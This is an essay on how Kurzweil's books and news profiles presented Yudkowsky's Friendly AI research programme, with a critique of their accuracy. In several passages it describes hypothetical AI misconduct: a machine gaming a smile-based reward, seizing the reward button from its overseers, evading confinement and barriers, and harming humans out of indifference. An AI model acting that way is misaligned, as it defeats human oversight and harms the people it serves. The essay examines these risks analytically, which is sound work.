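# Friendly AI in popular science writing, from Kurzweil to Barrat

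## What Friendly AI meant to the people who proposed it

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way however capable the machine becomes. The phrase also names the research programme for building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it, and from 2001 a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published his long technical texts on the subject. Most outsiders never read them and instead learned of the idea from Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), newspaper and magazine articles, or James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Judging those accounts requires a fair statement of the original idea.

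Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, it described its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The early texts are therefore the working papers of people who meant to build the machine themselves, which partly explains their tone and length.

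### Three schools of thought about the Singularity

Much of the later confusion started with the name of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. A "Singularity" is, loosely, a break in history that follows from greater-than-human intelligence, but writers have used the word for different claims. Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought in a short essay on the institute's blog (MIRI, 2007) and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger version.

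The accelerating-change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few did. In its strong form, it claims that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that forecasters can predict when new inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school. He credited the event-horizon school to Vernor Vinge, who coined the term. It holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the present and, in its strong form, that nobody can predict that future at all. For example, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

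Yudkowsky put himself in the third school, the intelligence explosion, together with I. J. Good, who had described the idea in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong form of the idea is that *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement triggers, exceeds one. If *k* is below one, a first improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, including itself. At *k* = 0.9994 that is about 1,670 improvements, after which the process dies out. At *k* = 1.0006 the sum has no limit, and growth continues until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky had used those two figures in 2006 in a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built up slowly, layer by layer, until its reaction suddenly became self-sustaining. The comparison shows how slow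 research could come before a very fast jump, but it gives no reason to think that *k* exceeds one for machine minds, so a sceptic can reasonably doubt the strong form.

Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who says that nobody can predict that far, and Good, whose machines would have outpaced the curve by then.

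Friendly AI is closely tied to the idea of an intelligence explosion. If AI improves gradually, people may have years to notice and correct a machine's bad goals, but if the first self-improving machine surpasses everyone within weeks, the goals it starts with determine the outcome. Preparation then matters more than the date, and MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to the case for taking AI risks seriously, disclaims any forecast of when such AI will come.

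Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people who mash the schools into "Singularity paste", and still more about those who learn of the subject third-hand and conclude that it is "geek religion". The institute was partly to blame, since a journalist could have learned from it to run the three schools together. In an abstract under the same title as that introduction, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described Good's intelligence explosion and said that later authors, including Kurzweil and Vinge, had called it the Singularity.

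### The 2001 book

Yudkowsky (2001) announced in an e-mail of 18 April, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that a first version of his text was circulating for comment. He had set out to write a small subpaper to an earlier work on AI design, but it grew to 740 kilobytes, about twice the length of everything else in that work. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The capital letter distinguishes the term from ordinary friendliness. The definition specifies behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like a human instinct for friendship.

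Yudkowsky was cautious in the way of an engineer who designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, rather than a forecaster who assumes half of it when estimating toll income. He therefore assumed an AI that goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), and was programmed by people who made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He also wrote that he thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he did not assume it only as a safety margin.

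He then divided the work into three problems. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is getting it to learn what is right, and structure is getting it to *want* to learn. He held that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that a machine with a sound structure could recover from its programmers' errors about content. His working model for content was "volition-based Friendliness", in which an AI would cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration and would try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

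The book also describes an extravagant possibility that Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario. A superintelligence serves as the operating system for all the matter in human space, making it as impossible to harm people without their consent as it is to break the conservation of momentum. He described the whole discussion as technically a side issue, so a reporter who led with it would have exaggerated its place in the book, even while describing it accurately.

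### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced his working model of what the machine should aim at. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

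He named three ways this can go wrong for any one person. The extrapolation may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or end so far from the person's present opinions that they could not recognise it ("distance"). The machine should act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and heed a distant "no" more readily than a distant "yes". If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

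The 2001 model relied mainly on individual choices and requests, while the later one corrects those requests for ignorance and haste, and pools them. The later model is also meant only as a starting point, a procedure for working out what people would want to run next, which might be something else entirely or nothing. Yudkowsky regarded this as a built-in escape hatch. But the programmers would still have some influence, because they have to choose the first definition of what someone "would want", and he conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers.

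He considered all this provisional. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world. He left the mistake in the published text to show that the work was unfinished, and added that he might scrap the proposal in 2005.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay updates only the part of his 2001 book, *Creating Friendly AI*, that describes the objective. He later went much further on his home page, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happened to share his name. That disclaimer covers the whole book because of its date, without identifying the arguments that had failed. Several of the book's arguments reappear in his later writing, so the disclaimer cannot sensibly apply to every page.

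### The chapter on global risk

The third text, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is a chapter for an academic audience in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks. The draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). In the chapter, Yudkowsky kept little of the 2001 design apparatus and concentrated on the mistakes people make when they think about machine minds.

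Yudkowsky called one of these the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone argues that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument jumps from what a machine can do to what it will do, without any account of its motives. Yudkowsky found the same jump in predictions that AI will wipe out humanity and in predictions that it will cure disease.

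He also distinguished technical failure, in which the code does not do what its programmer thinks it does, from philosophical failure, in which the code works as intended but the programmer wanted the wrong thing. His example of philosophical failure was a programmer who builds in a favourite political system. This commits the machine to a means, which it cannot reconsider when the results are bad.

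### Five claims

A faithful account of Friendly AI has to convey five claims.

1. *An AI's motives are a design choice and need not resemble ours, so it can do harm without malice.* In 2001 Yudkowsky devoted a long chapter to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into other things, and argued there that selfishness is a product of evolution. In the 2006 draft he added the threatening half: an AI may neither hate people nor love them and still have a use for the atoms they consist of. Some of his opponents accept part of this. Caplan (2016), an economist answering Yudkowsky point by point, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the formulation too "jargony" to judge.

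2. *Fixed rules and confinement are unreliable against a much more intelligent system, so it must want the right outcome.* This is in the 2001 book as a constraint on designers, who may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and who should assume that nobody can restrain it by force. The 2006 draft repeats it with an example: a smarter machine could take the "reward button" away from the people who hold it.

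3. *Its goals must survive its own redesign.* In 2001 Yudkowsky required Friendliness to last through drastic changes in the machine's intelligence, worldview and architecture. By 2006 he was answering a common objection, that an AI able to rewrite its own code will break any constraint. Being able to change one's goals, he replied, is different from wanting to; he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. That leaves accidents. For those he suggested formal proof, which engineers already used to check chips with 155 million transistors, but he only sketched the idea, and a proof can show no more than that a program meets its specification.

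4. *What to aim at is itself an unsolved problem.* "I still have not answered the question of what constitutes Friendly behavior," Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, some pages into the book. The 2004 essay is his fullest attempt. Even there he ranked the question below the technical one of giving a machine any stable goal that does not kill everyone, and he grumbled that people preferred it because it was more fun to argue about.

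5. *The work must come first, because a mistake may be beyond correction.* The 2001 version is the slogan "Get it right the first time", by which he meant no *unrecoverable* errors; ordinary programmer error he considered nearly certain. In the 2006 draft he rejected the reply that Friendly AI can wait until there is AI, since the techniques would take years to develop and the warning might be short. This claim leans on the intelligence explosion much more heavily than the others do. Someone who expects slow progress over decades can accept the first four and feel no urgency.

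Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig conveyed most of the idea in three sentences of their standard AI textbook. They wrote that designers should build friendliness in from the start, recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will change, and give it goals that stay friendly through those changes. The Wikipedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* reproduced the passage in January 2013.

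### A machine told to make people happy

Friendly AI differs from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, though newcomers tend to associate the two. Asimov's fictional robots are built to avoid harming a human being or allowing one to come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect themselves, with the earlier law taking priority in any conflict. To see the difference, suppose that programmers want an AI to make people happy. Happiness is hard to put into code, so they train the machine to recognise smiles and reward it for producing them. Bill Hibbard proposed something close to this in 2001, using voices and body language as well as faces.

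While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so every test looks good. As it becomes far more capable, it gains other ways to satisfy the same measure. If its detector also responds to tiny pictures of smiley faces, it can make trillions of those, and people become an obstacle. This can happen without the machine malfunctioning or turning against its makers.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from reward, with one particular kind of neural network, and accused him of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. By then Hibbard had also revised his proposal so that the machine would learn to recognize happiness from people's expressions of agreement. His objection weakens the smiley-face example as a forecast, but it does less to answer the underlying worry, which requires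 only some gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure, and a machine strong enough to find that gap.

An Asimov-style remedy would add a law against harming anyone. But "harm" needs a definition just as "happy" did, and a good definition of harm would still leave out nearly everything else people value. In 2004 Yudkowsky illustrated this by representing human values as the sum *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅, with one term for each thing people care about. If the programmers manage rough copies of only the first ten, a machine that maximises those ten will give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain, so it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. (The figure 245 is illustrative, and he noted that human psychology does not really work through such functions.) The laws sound adequate because the listener fills in the missing terms, as an attentive human student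 would. A Friendly AI, as he conceived it, would want to learn those terms and accept correction about them, rather than follow a list of laws as Asimov's robots do.

### What was in print, and when

An article from 2001 can fairly be judged only by what its writer could have read at the time. In late April, that was a very long draft, a few days old, and the institute's web pages. Coherent extrapolated volition and the giant cheesecake example did not exist yet. By June, the book contained the essentials of all five claims, although the fourth was an acknowledged gap with a working model in its place. Kurzweil, publishing in 2005, could have used the 2004 essay but not the chapter on global risk, while Barrat, publishing in 2013, could have used all of this material. A reporter who took the Sysop Scenario seriously in the summer of 2001 was describing what the institute had just published,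 so Yudkowsky's later disclaimer is no reason to fault that reporting.

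## Kurzweil's page on "unfriendly" AI in The Singularity Is Near

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose company introduced a large-vocabulary speech-recognition system in 1987. He had written two books on thinking machines before *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. Its eighth chapter covers the promise and dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR. He used "robotics" to mean strong AI, his term for machine intelligence at or above the human level. The chapter includes his main discussion of Friendly AI, a three-paragraph section of about 250 words on p. 420 titled "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI".

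Kurzweil starts from the broadcast architecture, a safeguard that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed for machines that copy themselves. Each machine would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so its makers could stop it from multiplying. Kurzweil points out that this works only because the machines are stupid, and that an intelligent one would easily get round it.

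He then discusses Yudkowsky in two sentences, 70 words in all. In the first, he credits Yudkowsky with having "extensively analyzed paradigms, architectures, and ethical rules" that may help a strong AI stay friendly to "biological humanity" once it can modify its own design. In the second, he reports Yudkowsky's view that, since nobody can recall a self-improving AI, we need to "get it right the first time", and its initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". Kurzweil gives his own answer to the problem in the third paragraph, which is nearly twice as long as those two sentences.

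The phrase "friendly AI" also appears about ten pages earlier in the chapter. Kurzweil called such proposals "useful for discussion" there, but wrote that it was infeasible at the time to find strategies that would "absolutely ensure" that future AI embodies human ethics and values. He did not describe any of the proposals there either.

### What Kurzweil had read

Endnote 45, attached to the two quotations, gives the Singularity Institute's home page and refers back to endnote 30. It describes the institute's aim as developing designs that "result in benevolence" before AI nears human level, and mentions the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. It names two other people working on the problem: Ben Goertzel, who was building a system called Novamente, and Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I.

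Endnote 30 lists Yudkowsky's 2001 book and his short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, which Kurzweil's website published in May 2001. Neither note mentions *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), so Kurzweil described Yudkowsky's programme as it stood in 2001.

He had good reason to take that programme seriously. Yudkowsky had printed two endorsements at the front of the 2001 book, from Goertzel and Eric Drexler. Drexler was a founder of the Foresight Institute, whose safety guidelines for nanotechnology Kurzweil set out at length and largely accepted. Drexler credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

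The two quotations are brief enough to mislead. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, a message to an e-mail discussion, Yudkowsky (2000) used close versions of both phrases and explained them. He granted that zero errors was an improbable goal but thought that zero *nonrecoverable* errors "should be doable", because the programmers can correct the AI while it is stupid, and it can recognise its own errors once it is smart. It is unclear whether Kurzweil knew of this message. Without some such explanation, most readers would take "zero nonrecoverable errors" as a demand for flawless engineering and dismiss it as impossible.

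### The space he gave to other dangers

Kurzweil wrote about nanotechnology much more thoroughly. On pp. 397–400, under the heading "... and Dangers", he worked out how long runaway nanobots (robots too small to see) would need to consume all life on Earth. He estimated that living matter contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and one nanobot about 10⁶. The nanobots would therefore have to make 10³⁹ copies, which would take 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours at a hundred seconds per doubling.

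He then corrected the estimate. Nanobots travel slowly, so a swarm spreading from one point would take weeks to circle the globe, and people would notice it. In a worse scenario, the nanobots would first spread quietly until they had used one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵, and then multiply everywhere at once. That second phase would need only about fifty doublings, which would take about ninety minutes.

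Kurzweil described the defences with similar care. He proposed a planetary immune system of police nanobots, answered the objection that it might attack what it was supposed to protect, and listed the Foresight Institute's rules. He also explained how a determined opponent could defeat the broadcast architecture, for example by altering a nanobot so that it passes on its copying codes instead of destroying them. He gave no worked scenario for AI, did not explain how a machine would come to do harm, and offered no design for a reader to examine.

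In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005) called the book good and Kurzweil the main educator on the subject. However, he found it "puzzling" that the book's pages on dangers gave scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

Kurzweil expected nanobots to end the threat from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI to eventually end the threat from malevolent nanobots. Unfriendly AI would then be an "even more compelling existential risk", meaning a danger to humanity's survival. His scheme included no later technology to protect people from AI.

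Timing partly explains the imbalance. Kurzweil wanted to fund defences against dangers roughly in the order they would arrive. Bioterrorism was already possible in 2005, but he didn't expect nanotechnology to need direct defences until the late 2010s. This approach makes sense for dangers that people can study as they approach, but Yudkowsky had argued that people might not get that chance with AI.

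### "Because it will be us"

Kurzweil called his own argument on p. 420 subtle. It runs as follows:

1. Strong AI will emerge in small steps from many different projects, and each step will have to win acceptance in an open market.
2. It will be part of our civilisation's infrastructure and "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains".
3. It will therefore reflect our values, "because it will be us".

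He warned that the alternative of secretive government programmes, together with the underground research he thought inevitable, would create an unstable environment in which dangerous applications would probably prevail.

The market can correct a bad product when it is only a nuisance that buyers can return. If a speech recogniser keeps mishearing people, they stop buying it, and the company fixes it or fails. But buyers judge a product by what it does for them now, so the machine trained to produce smiles would sell very well while it was weak. It would become a problem once it no longer needed anyone's approval, and Kurzweil had just accepted that nobody could recall it by then. Releasing a product to see whether the market accepts it is also a form of trial and error, and earlier in the chapter he had written that "we cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks.

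It is also doubtful that AI would advance in small steps. Kurzweil wrote that AI would "necessarily soar past" human intelligence after reaching it, because it would combine human strengths with a machine's speed, memory and ease of sharing knowledge. In an endnote to his fifth chapter, he quoted the writer Damien Broderick on a self-improving "seed AI" that might run very slowly for a time and then improve itself "convulsively". If that happened, the market could no longer influence AI after the last ordinary product. If progress stayed gradual, as Kurzweil's smooth growth curves suggest, people would have many chances to notice a machine behaving badly, and the first premise would be much stronger. The argument therefore relies heavily on his forecast of the pace.

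Hibbard objected that an unregulated market would make AI an extension of existing military and economic competition. Those who could afford AI would keep all their competitive instincts and pull ahead until the gaps in intelligence between people exceeded the present gap between people and their pets. This could happen whether AI enhanced human brains, as Kurzweil hoped, or consisted of separate machines serving their owners.

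Kurzweil himself supplied the best counterexample to the second premise. A few pages after the nanobot calculations, he asked who would control the nanobots in our bodies and whom they would be "talking to". He wrote that a government, an extremist group or a clever individual could put trillions of undetectable nanobots into a water supply and use them to influence or even control people's thoughts. These nanobots would be intimately embedded in people's bodies and brains but would serve someone else's purposes.

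The merger may not last, either. Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to predominate quickly. On p. 424 he wrote of a time when the biological part would be gone, and said of that time only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential".

The remaining step in the argument is from "it will be us" to "it will reflect our values". Earlier in the chapter, Kurzweil counted any nonbiological intelligence derived from human civilisation as still human. By that definition, every AI that people build is "us", including one that kills everybody, so nobody can use the label to judge whether a given machine is safe. If "us" means something narrower, such as people who have enhanced their own minds, the argument does bear on values, but it no longer covers a machine that nobody has merged with.

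Hibbard asked, "But which of us?" He expected the answer to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and other people later if the powerful allowed it. He added that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too, and that control "reflects our values" in the same loose sense. He was sure Kurzweil would not have preferred an open market in warheads to the secretive government programmes that guarded them. That October, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard thought AI more dangerous than viruses or warheads and saw no reason for it to have weaker safeguards.

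The nuclear comparison shows that human ownership does not make a technology safe. It is less useful as a model for controlling AI, because governments can monitor uranium and enrichment plants much more easily than software. Kurzweil could fairly have replied that a ban would be hard to enforce. He made a similar argument against his main opponents in this chapter, who wanted to stop or limit whole fields of research. The environmentalist Bill McKibben was one of them, and many readers had taken Joy for another. Kurzweil held that only a totalitarian world government could stop such research, and that even then it would continue in secret.

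Yudkowsky wanted to build Friendly AI and had little faith in governments. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) had attacked him for this distrust, since Yudkowsky's 2001 book predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". On regulation, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were closer to each other than either was to Hibbard. Kurzweil's warning about secretive government programmes, which closes the passage on p. 420, therefore has no bearing on the proposal he had just reported.

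### The conflict between p. 420 and p. 424

Kurzweil ended the chapter's argument with a programme for defence against all three technologies. He called for tens of billions of dollars a year in defensive research, faster approval of medical technologies, random blood testing for unknown germs and stronger international bodies. In the last item, on p. 424, he said these measures would be inadequate against strong AI.

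Kurzweil's main strategy for AI was to make it more likely that future machines would hold "values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity". He thought people could best do this by fostering those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. But he saw no alternative, because "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". He reasoned that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one.

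Four pages earlier, Kurzweil had reported a technical strategy, Yudkowsky's, without saying that it could not work. His reason for ruling out such a strategy applies to barriers such as locked rooms, passwords and the broadcast architecture, which stop a machine from doing what it is trying to do, whereas Yudkowsky proposed building a machine that would not try to do harm in the first place.

Hibbard objected that Kurzweil's claim does not hold if designers make the more intelligent machine "not want to circumvent protective measures". He expected some people to build machines that broke the rules, and proposed using rule-abiding AIs to detect and eliminate those machines. This closely resembles Kurzweil's plan for police nanobots. Kurzweil had called the nanotechnology defences very difficult but necessary, and Hibbard thought the same reasoning should apply to AI.

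Hibbard showed that Kurzweil had given no reason to think building such a machine was impossible, but he did not prove that anyone could build one. His own method, training on smiles, had the weakness that Yudkowsky soon pointed out. Kurzweil's earlier remark, that nobody could yet "absolutely ensure" good values in an AI, was much easier to defend, and Yudkowsky could have accepted it without abandoning the research.

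The reason given on p. 424 also undermines Kurzweil's own strategy. Fostering liberty and tolerance is an attempt by a lesser intelligence to influence a greater one. If a superior mind will always escape such influence, it can discard inherited values as easily as it can break a code. The strategy can succeed only if the machine wants to keep the values it started with. Yudkowsky was working on that problem, and Kurzweil relied on a solution to it without naming it. By "purely", Kurzweil may have meant only that technical work is not enough without a decent society around it, which would soften the conflict. But then he needed to say what the technical part would be, and elsewhere in the programme he offered only general support for efforts to anticipate the defences that strong AI would require.

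### A defence of Kurzweil, and a score

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked in 2013 that Kurzweil was no Pollyanna, and the book's eighth chapter shows that Kurzweil did not ignore danger. He wrote there that there would be "no absolute protection against strong AI", described intelligence as inherently impossible to control, and admitted that his strategy was "certainly not foolproof". He had also testified to Congress in 2003 about the risks of nanotechnology.

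But he could see the danger clearly and still give a poor account of the research meant to deal with it. The table compares his chapter with the five claims a faithful account of Friendly AI has to convey.

| Claim | What Kurzweil told his readers | Conveyed? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's motives are a design choice, so it can do harm without malice | He wrote of "unfriendly", "malicious" and "pathological" AI, and of "abuses", but did not describe harm from indifference | No |
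| Rules and confinement are unreliable, so the machine must want the right outcome | He stressed that barriers would fail, then denied that any purely technical strategy could work | First half only |
| Its goals must survive its own redesign | He said so in one clause on p. 420 | Yes |
| What to aim at is an unsolved problem | He named a few liberal values and admitted an "apparent lack of consensus" about values | Barely |
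| The work must come first, because a mistake may be beyond correction | He reported that nobody could recall such an AI, but would increase support for defences only as strong AI came closer | Second half only |

The first omission is the most serious. A reader who has never heard that a machine could harm people without hating them will probably picture a rebellion, as in a film, or a criminal misusing a tool. Raising the machine among decent people sounds like a reasonable precaution against a rebellion, and spreading the technology widely makes sense as a defense against a criminal. Neither would help with a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal exactly as its makers wrote it.

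### Alignment in The Singularity Is Nearer

Kurzweil returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). An essay adapted from the book (Kurzweil 2024, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*) discusses alignment, by then the usual name for the problem of giving AI systems goals that suit people. It does not mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. Kurzweil wrote that we should focus on making AI "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", which he presented as a better hope than relying on human control.

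His reason was the merger of people and machines. He expected devices connecting brains to computers to add nonbiological parts to our decision-making from the 2030s, and human thought to be largely nonbiological by the end of that decade. It would then be unclear what "human" control meant. In 2005 he had given the same merger as a reason to think AI would share our values anyway.

He also called "eliciting latent knowledge" a promising line of technical research and described it as an attempt to make an AI tell people everything relevant that it knows when they ask, instead of what it thinks they want to hear. He thought people would need such methods because they would not be able to follow most of a superintelligent machine's decisions, even with an explanation. He compared this to a Go program so much stronger than the best human player that even that player could not fully understand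 its reasons. By the reasoning of p. 424, a technical measure that people design for a mind greater than their own could not work, but Kurzweil did not say that he had changed his mind.

Kurzweil had moved towards Hibbard's view on competition. He now wrote that military powers would have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI, and that the race made them more likely to neglect alignment. He still thought it very hard to usefully restrict any basic AI capability. But he found "encouraging signs" in the European Union's AI Act and in the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged in 2023 to give priority to safe AI development. He expected early regulation to contain mistakes and thought the important question was how quickly policymakers could learn from them.

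The argument of p. 420 is still there, in almost the same words. Each step towards superintelligence is "subject to market acceptance", and AI will reflect our values because "in an important sense it will *be* us". Kurzweil now called this "one hopeful argument", whereas in 2005 he had presented it as his own belief. He then said that the most important way to keep AI safe was to improve human governance and institutions. He also hoped that the powers of AI would be widely distributed, so that its effects would reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This at least partly answers the question of which of us the machine will resemble, but he did not explain who would distribute those powers or why those in the lead would agree to it.

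When Kurzweil was growing up, most people around him thought nuclear war almost inevitable. He also took comfort from the restraint since then, which he saw as proof that people can handle dangerous technologies. The example supports his hope that disaster is avoidable, but it gives much less support to the market argument because governments kept nuclear weapons out of the market, as Hibbard had pointed out in 2005.

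Kurzweil's general outlook has changed less than his vocabulary. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed him in about 2025, said he kept his "characteristic optimism" even when discussing AI safety. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, interpreted his career as an attempt to prepare people to merge with their machines and to correct the popular picture of AI as an external threat, which the murderous computer HAL in the film *2001* did much to establish. That reading also helps explain why he gave Yudkowsky so little space in 2005. Friendly AI starts from a machine that is separate from us and has its own goals, whereas Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge.

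## The researcher as the story: news and magazine profiles

Kurzweil gave Yudkowsky two sentences and told readers nothing about him as a person. Journalists, by contrast, often presented Friendly AI in profiles, which explain an idea through the life of the person who holds it. The form suits newspapers because a person's age and history are easier to follow and check than an argument about the goals of a machine that nobody has built. But space is limited, so facts about the person leave little room for the idea. Readers may also mistake their opinion of the person for an opinion of the idea.

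### "Making HAL Your Pal"

Declan McCullagh's article "Making HAL Your Pal" appeared on Wired News on 19 April 2001, the day after Yudkowsky released his first draft on Friendly AI. In a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky had invited academics and futurists to comment on the draft. It was 740 kilobytes long, so few people can have read all of it before the article appeared.

*More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001) is an e-mail that McCullagh sent to his own mailing list. It includes the article's summary and opening words, along with Yudkowsky's reaction to them. In the summary, McCullagh asked what would keep an AI friendly once it became far smarter than humans, and wrote that the Singularity Institute claimed to have the answers. He opened the article with "Eliezer Yudkowsky has devoted his young life to an undeniably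 unusual pursuit", calling the pursuit unusual before explaining what it was.

McCullagh reported that Yudkowsky was 21 and had attended neither high school nor college, and gave his score on the SAT, the American university entrance test. McCullagh also revisited Yudkowsky's old essays about saving the world, quoted an unnamed AI researcher who dismissed the work, and said who had invented the idea of the Singularity. He covered the proposal itself in one line about friendliness built into the machine and a passage on Asimov's laws of robotics, but did not explain how anyone would make a machine friendly.

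It conveys the five claims poorly. The line on built-in friendliness implies that designers determine a machine's motives, which is part of the first claim. McCullagh did not explain that the machine has to *want* the right outcome, so anyone who knew Asimov's robots would naturally have imagined a list of laws. The word "keep" in the summary only hints at the third claim, that the goals must last as the machine changes. The summary is misleading on the fourth claim because it implies that the institute had the answers, when Yudkowsky had written in the draft's successor that he still had not answered the question of what Friendly behaviour is. The fifth claim comes across only through the fact that the institute was publishing guidelines for a machine that did not exist.

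Yudkowsky did not accuse McCullagh of getting any facts wrong, at least in the part of his letter that McCullagh circulated. The details about Yudkowsky's age and schooling were accurate and interesting to news readers, but they took up too much of the story.

### What Yudkowsky wanted in the article

Yudkowsky complained that there was "too much about me". He wanted at least one technical detail that might make a reader who knew some cognitive science curious, and he suggested probabilistic supergoals.

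A supergoal is a machine's final goal. In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should treat what its programmers say about that goal as evidence about what is right, and should remain open to correction. If the machine is 90% sure that it ought to make people smile, a programmer who says "that isn't what I meant" gives it a reason to revise the goal. A machine that was certain of the goal would have no such reason. The idea has an obvious gap, since somebody must still decide what counts as evidence, and a specialist could have challenged it on that point immediately. A news article would have had room for this explanation.

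Yudkowsky also offered a much shorter version, "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do", which would have covered most of the second claim.

He rightly blamed some of this on his own inexperience with reporters. He even called the summary "great", although it credited the institute with answers it did not have. He asked people to judge his present work rather than his schooling. He wrote that a hostile reaction from a distinguished scientist neither proves nor disproves a theory that anyone would expect to be controversial.

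Yudkowsky had an early chance to see whether people would judge the content. The article reached the Extropians list, an e-mail forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life, and he grumbled that he now had to go through a stage of "skeptical incredulity" with the outside world. Eugene Leitl, another member, answered that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not, and sided with McCullagh's unnamed researcher, who wanted to see running code. Adrian Tymes agreed. Months earlier he had offered to help with Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky planned to create, and he was still waiting for the notes. He urged Yudkowsky to publish every detail while the publicity lasted, because it might be the project's only chance for years.

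Yudkowsky replied that the institute had one full-time worker, who was busy with Friendly AI. When Goertzel had asked how to make his own AI system, Webmind, Friendly, Yudkowsky had put aside his other work and written him a paper with diagrams in about a week. Webmind then collapsed, and the institute lost its test case. Brian Atkins, the institute's director, added that they hoped to start coding their own AI late that year, probably in Python, and did not depend on Flare. He also warned that anything on Yudkowsky's older website not updated since the previous autumn was out of date. Old essays were therefore a poor guide to the institute's proposals in April 2001, though they were still fair evidence of its founder's ambitions.

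Atkins asked people to read the Friendly AI draft and joked about a free lunch for anyone whose comment made it into the text. Five days after the article, members were still arguing about Flare. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had written up Friendly AI but not yet Flare, and asked his critics to discuss what they could read. Matthew Gingell declined, writing that choosing an airbag for "an imaginary hydrogen bomb" was handwaving on top of handwaving.

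These futurists could easily read the draft online, so newspapers are not solely to blame for the neglect of the argument. The demand for running code is fair to a group that promises to build an AI, but much less fair to a warning about one, since the only complete demonstration would be a machine that nobody knew how to make. Gingell's airbag is a better objection because it bears directly on the fifth claim. If safety features depend on details of a design that nobody has, early work on them may well be wasted. That objection can be made to some of the 2001 book, especially the parts that specify an architecture. It applies less to the reasoning about a machine that is certain of a wrong goal, since that reasoning assumes very little about how the machine works.

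### From one man to a movement

*The Intelligent Universe*, a longer article in the summer 2010 issue of the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve, covers both Yudkowsky and his argument, though it is mostly about Kurzweil and the movement around the Singularity. It introduces Yudkowsky as "a bearded, convivial prodigy" who speaks in formal sentences and is proud of not having a PhD. The next paragraph describes a superintelligence built to make paperclips, which takes people apart for their atoms without despising them.

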